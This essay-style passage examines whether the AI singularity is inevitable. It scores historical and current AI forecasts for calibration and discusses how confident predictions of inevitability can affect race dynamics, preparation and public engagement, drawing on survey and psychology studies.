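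Grace's game shows when they are right. At a 50 percent risk, A should hold back if it thinks B is less than 20 percent likely to build. If someone convinces A that B is bound to build because nobody can stop the technology, A's best choice is to build too. If the same argument convinces B, both end up with −6 instead of the 0 they could have had, though only their beliefs have changed.

The usual reply is that the incentives exist whatever anyone believes. The game supports this at a 20 percent risk, because A does better by building whatever it expects B to do. Ordinary commerce supports it too. An AI system that writes software earns money from customers who have never heard of the singularity, and companies would keep improving such systems even if nobody predicted where they would lead.

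Still, nobody has owned a superintelligence, so both its value and its danger are estimates. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, not the actual danger. A government that raised its estimate of the risk from 20 to 60 percent would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma, even if the technology stayed the same. The incentives therefore depend on what governments believe about AI, even though they are partly independent of what governments believe about their rivals.

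Scientists in Britain and the United States, some of them refugees from the Nazis, urged their governments to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would do so first. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt it on an industrial scale, and late in 1944 Allied investigators found that there was no German bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left it on grounds of conscience. By then the project had enough money, people and military purpose to continue without the mistaken belief that had helped to start it.

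## How confident forecasts have turned out

The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb were wrong, though their fear was reasonable when they acted on it. A reckless guess can also turn out right. One result therefore can't show whether a forecaster was too sure. Judging that requires a record of many forecasts and how sure the forecaster claimed to be of each.

### Measuring over-confidence

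Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50 percent.

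Suppose that events of some kind happen 80 percent of the time, and that forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives each event a 99 percent chance scores 0.0001 when it happens and 0.9801 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.9801, or 0.196. A forecaster who says 80 percent averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.160. Overconfidence makes the first forecaster's average score worse by 0.036.

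In four cases out of five, however, the over-confident forecaster gets the better score. If the singularity arrives, the people who called it certain will score best on that one event, but they may still have been too sure.

"Inevitable", taken literally, means a probability of 100 percent. If something forecast at 100 percent fails to happen, the Brier score gives the forecast a penalty of 1, its maximum, while the logarithmic score, another common rule, gives an infinite penalty. Neither rule can penalize a claim with no date, because an advocate can always say that the singularity will come later.

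### The dated forecasts

| Forecast | Made in | Deadline | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams: progress accelerates towards infinity | 1909 | About 2025 | Wrong |
| Herbert Simon: machines can do any work a person can | 1965 | 1985 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 1966 | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vernor Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 | 1993 | 2030 | Open |
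| Ray Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2005 | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil: the singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Adams reached his date by treating periods of history as phases of matter and assuming that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. A "mechanical" phase from 1600 to 1900 lasted 300 years, so an "electric" phase would last about 17, and an "ethereal" phase of pure thought about 4, ending in 1921. He then allowed that the mechanical phase might run until 2000. In that case, the electric phase would last 20 years and the ethereal phase about 4.5, ending around 2025.

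The forecast date depends on the unit of time, because the calculation takes square roots. There is no historical reason to use years. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months and the last one about 8, so thought reaches its limit in 1905.

Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, stated his forecast without hedging. If that meant 95 percent confidence, his Brier score was 0.90. Good said only that the machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. If that meant 55 percent, he scored 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. Neither forecast came true, but only Simon was clearly too sure.

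Vinge knew about this record. He mentioned the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years, and he gave calendar dates to avoid the same charge. The first half of his forecast held, since the singularity did not happen before 2005. He also described a scenario without a singularity, in which hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around 2005, but chip makers put more processors side by side, and total performance kept growing.

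Vernor Vinge's window for the arrival of "greater than human intelligence" closes at the end of 2030, and it may be hard to tell whether he was right, because the phrase doesn't specify how many abilities a machine must be better at. AI already beats nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but it fails at tasks that an office worker finds easy.

Platt's joke has some evidence behind it. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date that near matters to the forecaster's audience, but few people will remember to check the prediction after so long.

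### Kurzweil's dates and his grades

Kurzweil's date for the singularity has a calculation behind it, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That adds 10²⁶ calculations per second every year, as much as all the brains.
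3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will be a billion times as powerful as all the brains. This is the singularity.

AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the singularity should wait until machines are a billion times as powerful as human brains, instead of coming when machines match brains in the early 2030s. A factor of a thousand would be just as defensible and would put the singularity in the later 2030s. The calculation also compares the computers made in one year with all human brains.

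Hardware is also behind schedule. A top consumer graphics card sold in 2025 for about $2,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ calculations per second at ordinary precision. To reach 10¹⁷ for $1,000 by 2032, performance per dollar would have to rise about 2,000-fold, doubling every eight months. Recently it has taken two years or more to double. AI systems use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

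Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass as human by 2029 looks much better. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, whose rules require the computer to pass in two-hour interviews. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute tests in which they also talked to a real person. These tests were much shorter than the bet requires, but few people in 1999 would have expected even this result. Kurzweil was wrong about the method, since engineers trained networks on enormous amounts of text instead of copying the brain.

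In 2010 Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and reported a success rate of 86 percent.

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the same set of predictions, and their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and 34 volunteers judged more than half of the 105 statements outright false.

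Much of the gap comes from the grading rules. The 86 percent includes "essentially correct" predictions, which came true a little late, and without them Kurzweil's own figure falls to 78 percent. A prediction that something will be "common" can pass because a few products exist or fail because most people don't own one. Kurzweil graded by what he had meant, while the volunteers had only the text and no stake in the result. The percentage also depends on how many separate predictions a paragraph is divided into.

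Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can compute his real Brier score. If he had given every prediction for 2009 a probability of 99 percent, he would have scored about 0.13 by his own grading and 0.49 if half of them were right. A score of 0.49 is nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50 percent. Getting half of a long list of specific ten-year predictions right is still impressive, as Armstrong also thought. Kurzweil may well know more about the future of technology than most people and still be far too confident in his predictions.

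### The doubters' record

People who expected machines to stay limited have made errors just as large. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. That summer, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a century or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19 years. Modis, who wrote that the singularity cannot happen, also set a ceiling for internet use that proved too low.

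These are anecdotes, and anyone could collect foolish quotations from either side. The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence because it records people's probabilities before the outcomes are known. In the summer and autumn of 2022 it ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

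Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than expected on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated them most. The clearest miss was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

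The institute's newer panel made similar mistakes. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 5, and earlier models had together already solved 3.

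The panel's next test was in the spring of 2026, when it forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

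These five failures are closer to one failure counted five times, because the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models caused all of them. They show that careful forecasters have tended to be too cautious about AI test results, but not that the same people are too cautious about AI's effect on the world. A model can reach the top of a benchmark years before firms reorganise around it, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the test and about right on the economy.

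Some forecasts that look like misses were consistent with what happened. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gives a 60 percent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, it came 14 years before the deadline. That must have surprised many of the panel, but the median expert had thought a solution by 2040 more likely than not.

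### Where forecasts stand now

Much of the apparent disagreement among current forecasts arises because they define the event differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. A single commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecasts whether most of its members will agree by 2100 that such a system exists.

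In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about two events. The first is high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a short list of tests including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its question about the first general AI system also requires the robotic skill to assemble a model car.

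The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. One of its milestones is AI that counts as a superhuman researcher, meaning that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could employ the best human team in the world. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also forecast AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

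| Forecasters and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that general AI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
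| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |

The survey's forecasts conflict, which should worry anyone who relies on them. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the same population of researchers forecast the first for 2047 and the second for 2116, and they can't be right about both. Their answers also change quickly. The date for every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, and the date for every occupation was 48 years earlier.

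None of these events is the singularity itself. The closest match comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave Level 10 an 11 percent chance and Level 9 a 24 percent chance. These experts therefore see a singularity by 2040 as a real possibility, but much less likely than Level 8, which they consider the most likely outcome.

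### How far the fast forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing probabilities and correcting them in public, and its corrections are good evidence of how uncertain forecasts of fast progress are. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. Many readers took this as the group's prediction, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, that other team members expected the explosion later still, and that readers might treat the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities.

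In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

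Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues had to revise their August forecasts of AI progress sharply less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely thanks to AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest in the group, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

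A calibrated forecaster should respond to new evidence, but a median that moves by a year or more several times in twelve months, and in both directions, will probably move again. Other close observers read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and he worries that some people are overreacting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the fast forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real research tasks AI could finish grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied.

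### Who answers the surveys

Surveys of experts would avoid relying on individual enthusiasts if the experts were a fair sample, but Fisher and Severini doubt that they are. People who answer questions about the arrival of general AI have probably already decided that it is worth taking seriously, and nobody can measure the opinions of those who don't respond. Fisher and Severini have in mind Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013 that is cited here in a 2025 edition. Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence*.

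The survey's breakdown by group gives a rough measure of this bias. Of its 170 respondents, 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants had the strongest reason to believe in it. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AI that can do most human jobs was 2040. The median was 2050 both for the 29 who replied out of the 100 most cited AI researchers and for the Greek association for AI, where only a tenth of members replied. The enthusiasts' date was about a decade earlier than that of these two groups. The bias is noticeable, but correcting for it would not change the forecast from likely to unlikely.

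However, the comparison can't detect a bias that all the groups share. If doubters in every group ignore the invitation, all the medians will be too early by an unknown amount. AI Impacts tried to limit this in 2023 by inviting everyone who had published in leading AI venues. About 15 percent replied, and most kinds of researcher replied at similar rates. Researchers who publish on AI may also share an optimism about it, or a tendency to underrate what other people's systems can do, as the specialists did with the Olympiad.

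### What the spread means for near-certainty

Differences in definition don't fully explain why the forecasters disagree. The institute's experts give an 80 percent chance of general AI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039, which together imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance of something at least as impressive before 2028. The experts answered in the spring, before METR's estimate, and some would give higher figures now, but closing the gap would take a very large shift. The experts also disagree among themselves, which according to Murphy and colleagues accounts for about half the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

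Anyone who is 99 percent sure of a singularity this century has to think that nearly all of these people are mistaken, and be almost certain of having found the mistake. Suppose an argument makes the singularity 99 percent likely if it is sound, you are 80 percent sure it is sound, and you would otherwise put the chance at 50 percent. Your overall probability should be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89 percent. To reach 98 percent, you would have to be 98 percent sure the argument is sound, and the record of such arguments since Adams doesn't justify that confidence.

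The same calculation applies to people who are 99 percent sure that there will be no singularity this century. If they are 80 percent sure of their argument and would otherwise put the chance of a singularity at 50 percent, they should put it at about 11 percent, roughly five times the chance superforecasters gave to the Olympiad medal.

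## How belief in inevitability can weaken preparation

Being too sure of a forecast does little harm unless it changes what people do. Max More expected a singularity himself, but he feared that certainty about it would make some believers passive. In his exchange with Kurzweil, published in 2002, he described "Passive Singularitarians" who treat the singularity as a form of salvation and leave it to others to bring about.

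### Waiting to be saved

More wrote that many people hold on to unexamined beliefs that promise paradise, and that millions of Christians look forward to a sudden rapture that will carry the saved to a better place. He thought the singularity could take on the same role, especially if people imagined it arriving on a particular date as the inevitable result of somebody else's work. He admired Vinge but disliked his talk of all the old rules vanishing in the blink of an eye, because it sounded so much like a rapture.

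His example was people who campaigned for much longer lives. He saw a "distressing number" who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. This was an impression rather than a count, and many people neglect their health without any theory about the future. The reasoning is also backwards, because someone who expects a cure for ageing in 2045 has more to gain from being alive then than someone who expects no cure.

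Kurzweil, the best-known believer in an inevitable singularity, sensibly tried to live long enough to reach it. In 2004 he and the doctor Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage*, subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever", and he took dozens of supplement pills a day, which may or may not have helped.

In his reply to More, Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity and wrote that people needed to pay attention to the ethics, but he still held that nobody could halt progress. He also defended the longing for salvation, suggesting that people may have it in order to anticipate the singularity. He gave no evidence for this, and this kind of thinking worried More.

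A person can consistently believe that an event is certain and that its outcome depends on what people do. Expectant parents buy a cot because they are nearly sure that a baby will arrive. Kurzweil's position is harder to hold, though, because the ethical and legal obstacles he compares to stones in a river are also the main tools people have for keeping technology ethical. He could answer that work on defences doesn't obstruct technological progress at all.

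### What preparation is worth

A small calculation shows what someone would have to believe for inaction to make sense. Suppose a government is thinking of paying for some preparation, such as research into controlling very capable AI. The preparation is worth

p × d × V − k,

where p is the chance that the singularity comes, d is how much the preparation raises the chance that it turns out well, V is the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one, and k is the cost. If p is 0.9, d is 0.1, V is 1,000 and k is 20, the preparation is worth 90 − 20, or 70. Each of the other rows changes one number.

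| Belief | Change | Worth of the preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity is very likely | None | 70 |
| It is certain to come | p = 1 | 80 |
| It is as likely as not | p = 0.5 | 30 |
| It will never come | p = 0 | −20 |
| It will go well whatever anyone does | d = 0 | −20 |
| It will go badly whatever anyone does | d = 0 | −20 |
| The money would do much more good elsewhere | k = 100 | −10 |

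Becoming certain that the singularity will come raises the value of preparing for it. With these numbers, preparation is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that it comes, is above 0.2, so certainty of arrival alone can't justify complacency. Someone who is sure of the event and thinks the stakes are high has a reason to do nothing only if they believe that d, the chance of a good outcome with the preparation minus the chance without it, is small. An optimist who puts both chances at 100 percent and a pessimist who puts both at zero have the same reason to do nothing, because each thinks d is zero.

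Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he came to doubt this, and the institute turned to making AI safe. He was no less sure that superintelligence was coming, but he had stopped believing it would go well by itself.

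The formula leaves out work to slow or stop the singularity, which changes p instead of d. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1,000, a bad one 0 and a world without a singularity 600. If a singularity has a 40 percent chance of going well, it is worth 400 on average, which is 200 less than no singularity, so a treaty that lowered p by 10 percentage points would be worth 20. Somebody who thinks p can't change will spend nothing on the treaty.

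Strong inevitability therefore undermines this kind of work directly, even when people reason correctly from it. If the claim is false, believing it can also help create the race that makes it look true. A commentary in ThePrint applies this to military AI, arguing that talk of inevitability favours arms races over arms control. It adds that AI companies have an obvious interest in such talk because they earn money when people adopt the technology.

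### How a confident forecast leads to neglect

If certainty that the singularity will arrive should make people prepare more, the harm must come from other beliefs that tend to accompany it. The British futurist David Wood lists several in *The Singularity Shadow*, a chapter on Transpolitica, a website he runs. He describes a shadow of confusion and wishful thinking around the idea of the singularity that includes determinism about the date and the outcome, hype about particular methods or companies, and complacency about risk. Wood thinks this shadow leads enthusiasts to plan badly and critics who notice their mistakes to dismiss the whole subject.

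People go from believing the singularity will come to believing it will go well partly because they assume that a supremely intelligent system would also be supremely ethical. Wood answers that an AI could be well on its way to superintelligence and still have serious design flaws. He also doubts that there is a single correct set of ethics, or that a superintelligence would agree with humans about what is right.

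Some of the people he calls complacent understand the risks but don't want to discuss them. They hope the singularity will cure the diseases of old age in time to save particular people, perhaps themselves. Suppose a five-year delay would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 percent, but an old man has a 40 percent chance of dying during the delay. His chance of benefiting falls from 50 to 36 percent. A twenty-year-old woman has only a 1 percent chance of dying in that time, so her chance of benefiting rises to about 59 percent. Their interests conflict, and the old man may want to hurry even if he is quite realistic about AI, so better forecasts wouldn't change his mind.

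Fatalism is the opposite mistake of reasoning from "it will come" to "nothing I do matters". Wood thinks that confidently predicted dates encourage it. A single citizen's effect on the outcome is tiny, and people can easily conclude that a whole society's effect is tiny too. Those who do may support no policy at all, even one that would raise d a great deal if millions of them supported it.

Planning for one date harms even people who intend to prepare. Suppose the singularity is certain to come eventually, and a preparation takes ten years and is useless until it is finished. A planner who is sure of 2045 can wait until 2035 to start. But if there is a 60 percent chance that the singularity comes before 2045, a preparation started in 2035 has only a 40 percent chance of being ready in time, and with the earlier numbers it is worth 20. A preparation started in 2026 would be ready in 2036.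 With a 25 percent chance that the singularity comes before then, it is worth 55.

In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Wood argues against predicting a single date because hardware trends leave out software. He points out that human-level AI might need a dozen new ideas or only one. Neural networks were a fringe interest until about 2012 and then quickly took over the field. He concludes that people should prepare for superintelligence arriving earlier than any median forecast. He also concludes that developers should test every change to an advanced system beforehand and watch constantly for signs of danger, precautions that are useful whatever the date.

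He prefers to give a range of dates with probabilities. His own estimate was about a 10 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050, which now looks late compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. A range can also be wrong, but people who give one have already admitted that they might need to be ready sooner.

People may also neglect disasters that could come before the singularity. Wood describes two cartoons that spread online in 2020. In Graeme MacKay's, a wave labelled COVID-19 approaches a city, with a bigger wave for recession behind it and a still bigger one for climate change. The blogger Alexander Kruel added two even larger waves, for bioterrorism and artificial intelligence. Wood found the second cartoon thought-provoking but warned against concluding that the smaller waves no longer matter, or that superintelligence will deal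 with them.

A pandemic or a war could wreck society before superintelligence exists. It could also damage politics so badly that developers and governments handle AI worse when it comes, and it would kill people whether or not a singularity followed. Suppose a singularity is certain unless such a disaster happens first, and the chance of that disaster is 10 percent. A programme that reduces this chance to 8 percent would raise the chance of reaching the singularity from 90 to 92 percent, and it would also save lives. Anyone who believes that only a catastrophe could prevent the singularity therefore has more reason than most people to work on preventing one.

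Preparation also needs the cooperation of people who don't follow the subject, and confident forecasters lose that cooperation when their predicted dates pass. In 1843 and 1844, tens of thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller expected the return of Christ, and some left their crops in the fields. Wood compares insisting on a narrow range of dates for the singularity to that kind of faith.

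A forecaster who sounded certain should lose more trust after a miss than one who sounded less sure. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be an expert or a guesser, and that a guesser's predictions come true 30 percent of the time. If an expert's predictions made with certainty come true 95 percent of the time, one confident miss lowers the listener's belief that the forecaster is an expert from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the forecaster had instead claimed a 60 percent chance, and an expert's 60 percent claims come true 60 percent of the time, the same miss would lower it only to about 36 percent. Few people will listen to the confident forecaster's next warning about AI, even though the forecaster may have had excellent reasons to worry.

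### Dennett's nearer danger

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett conceded that a machine takeover was possible in principle, but compared the idea to an urban legend, which combines a little plausibility with an enjoyable scare. He thought the whole subject distracted from the more pressing danger that people would give "basically clueless machines" authority far beyond their competence.

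Each step towards that danger makes sense when people take it. They use calculators instead of doing long arithmetic on paper, and they follow satellite navigation because it finds routes better than they do. Once a machine diagnoses an illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a lawsuit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with relying on machines as long as people don't overestimate how much the machines understand or lose the skills the machines replace, but he doubted that people would manage either. He also feared that society could collapse within days if the internet failed.

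In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most services recovered within days. The outage supports Dennett's point about dependence, though it was much smaller than the failure he feared.

In the formula, his objection concerns k, the cost of preparing. Money and attention spent on the singularity can't go to nearer problems, and if those problems are urgent enough, the true cost exceeds the benefit. Someone can accept this and still think a singularity likely. The objection is weaker when one measure addresses both the singularity and the nearer problems. Limits on what AI systems may do without a person's approval could be such a measure.

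Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Present harms concerned them more throughout. The experiments didn't measure effects on research budgets or legislators' time, where one subject can more easily crowd out another.

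### What the psychological studies found

Psychologists can test whether certainty makes people passive. Nobody seems to have published the most obvious experiment, which would persuade one random group that the singularity is inevitable and another that it is only likely, then compare what they do to prepare. The evidence comes from an experiment about dates, workshops with teenagers, and studies of elections, laws and other subjects that only partly resemble the singularity.

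The closest evidence is a survey experiment from March 2024, in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang questioned 2,440 American adults, according to ScienceBlog. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI capable of threatening jobs by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and a control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant one. Support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income barely changed. Oddly, the 2060 date produced more worry about job losses than the earlier dates.

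Menon and Zhang expected an early date to mobilise people, and it didn't. It didn't paralyse them either, though Wood's remark about fatalism might suggest it would. But the study can't show what certainty does, because every group read that the technology was coming, and reading one short text is very different from believing something for years.

The best evidence that people slide from thinking "it will come" to thinking "it will go well" comes from an older paper, "Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo" (2002), by Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost. In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave people different estimates of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a Bush presidency as more desirable when they thought it more likely, and they did the same for Gore, but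 people without a party preference did not. Students who read about changes in tuition fees showed a similar pattern.

This is a real effect on people who had a stake in the result, and it is in the direction More feared. But it is limited, because a Democrat who dislikes Bush a little less may still vote against him, and the experiment measured opinions rather than effort.

"Inaugurating Rationalization" (2018), by Kristin Laurin, describes three field studies of people's responses to real changes. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. People in Ontario rationalised a smoking ban in the same way, and Americans rationalised Donald Trump's presidency more just after his inauguration. People therefore do much of their rationalising once a change is real. Their tendency to rationalise the singularity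 may be fairly weak while it is still a forecast, but could become stronger just when society most needed people to object.

Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons had earlier found, in "Reactance Versus Rationalization" (2012), that people who read that a restriction, such as a lower speed limit, would definitely take effect tended to view it more favourably. When there was a small chance that it wouldn't, they tended to resist it. Psychologists call such resistance reactance, and Futures Garden's *Reactance and future narratives* argues that people also push back when somebody insists that a future is inevitable. If the 2012 result carries over to the singularity, the difference between "inevitable" and "very likely" could affect people's behaviour far more than a few percentage points normally would. But it may not carry over, because a government imposes a speed limit, and people who resent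 it know whom to blame.

Elections provide evidence that people can make less effort when they feel sure of an outcome. "Projecting Confidence" (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, compared presenting the same forecast as an expected vote share and as a chance of winning. A candidate with an expected vote of 52 percent and a standard error of 2 points has about an 84 percent chance of winning, and many people misunderstand the chance of winning. Forecasts presented that way made people more certain of the result. In a game where voting cost money, lopsided chances also made people less likely to vote. In American surveys, people who expected a clear victory were a few percentage points less likely to report having voted.

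The comparison with the singularity is loose. An election forecast predicts the outcome voters care about, so a voter who trusts it has reason to think one more vote won't matter. A forecast that the singularity will come doesn't predict whether it will go well. The study is evidence that people work less when they think the result is settled. That supports the worry that people who believe the singularity will go well will prepare less for it, but it doesn't support the same worry about people who believe only that it will come.

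Predictions about people's behaviour can also influence that behaviour. In the experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI's prediction of their choice led some people to give up a guaranteed reward. They treated their choice partly as a sign of what the system had predicted. The effect persisted after they had repeatedly seen the system get their choices wrong, and predictions from a human expert had a stronger effect. A confident expert on the singularity might similarly narrow the futures that people think possible, but these experiments concerned small personal choices.

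The closest study of young people's beliefs, *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026), draws on workshops rather than an experiment. The workshops were held in 2024 and 2025 with German school students aged 15 to 18. The students repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and felt they had little influence over it. Many had set limits on their screen time and then switched them off, and they blamed their own weakness rather than the design of the apps. The paper calls this outlook "AI resignation" and traces it partly to public talk of AI as inevitable.

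Workshops like these are good for finding out how teenagers describe their lives, but they can't separate the effect of talk of inevitability from the effect of spending forty hours a week on a phone. There was no comparison group of students who had heard less of that talk. The students may have come to feel helpless more from failing to limit their screen time than from hearing any prediction.

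*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* covers 37,097 people in 38 European countries, most of whom expected AI to replace jobs rather than create them. The researchers link this belief to lower political engagement. However, someone can think AI will destroy jobs without thinking it inevitable. ScienceBlog, discussing what appears to be the same research, is hopeful because people can still be persuaded to change their beliefs.

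*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children mobilised them most and warnings about human extinction least. People who want the public to prepare for a singularity may therefore do better to talk about its nearer effects.

### When belief leads to preparation

Believing that AI is coming has often led people to prepare. In *Hospital Human Resource Managers' Perspectives on Organizational Readiness for Generative AI Skills*, the managers did not regard generative AI as optional in the long run, but they concluded their hospitals weren't yet ready to require every employee to use it. In *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, hospice staff and people who cared for relatives with dementia also thought AI would inevitably change society, and said people would need to be ready. Both studies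 drew on the views of small groups, and neither was about superintelligence.

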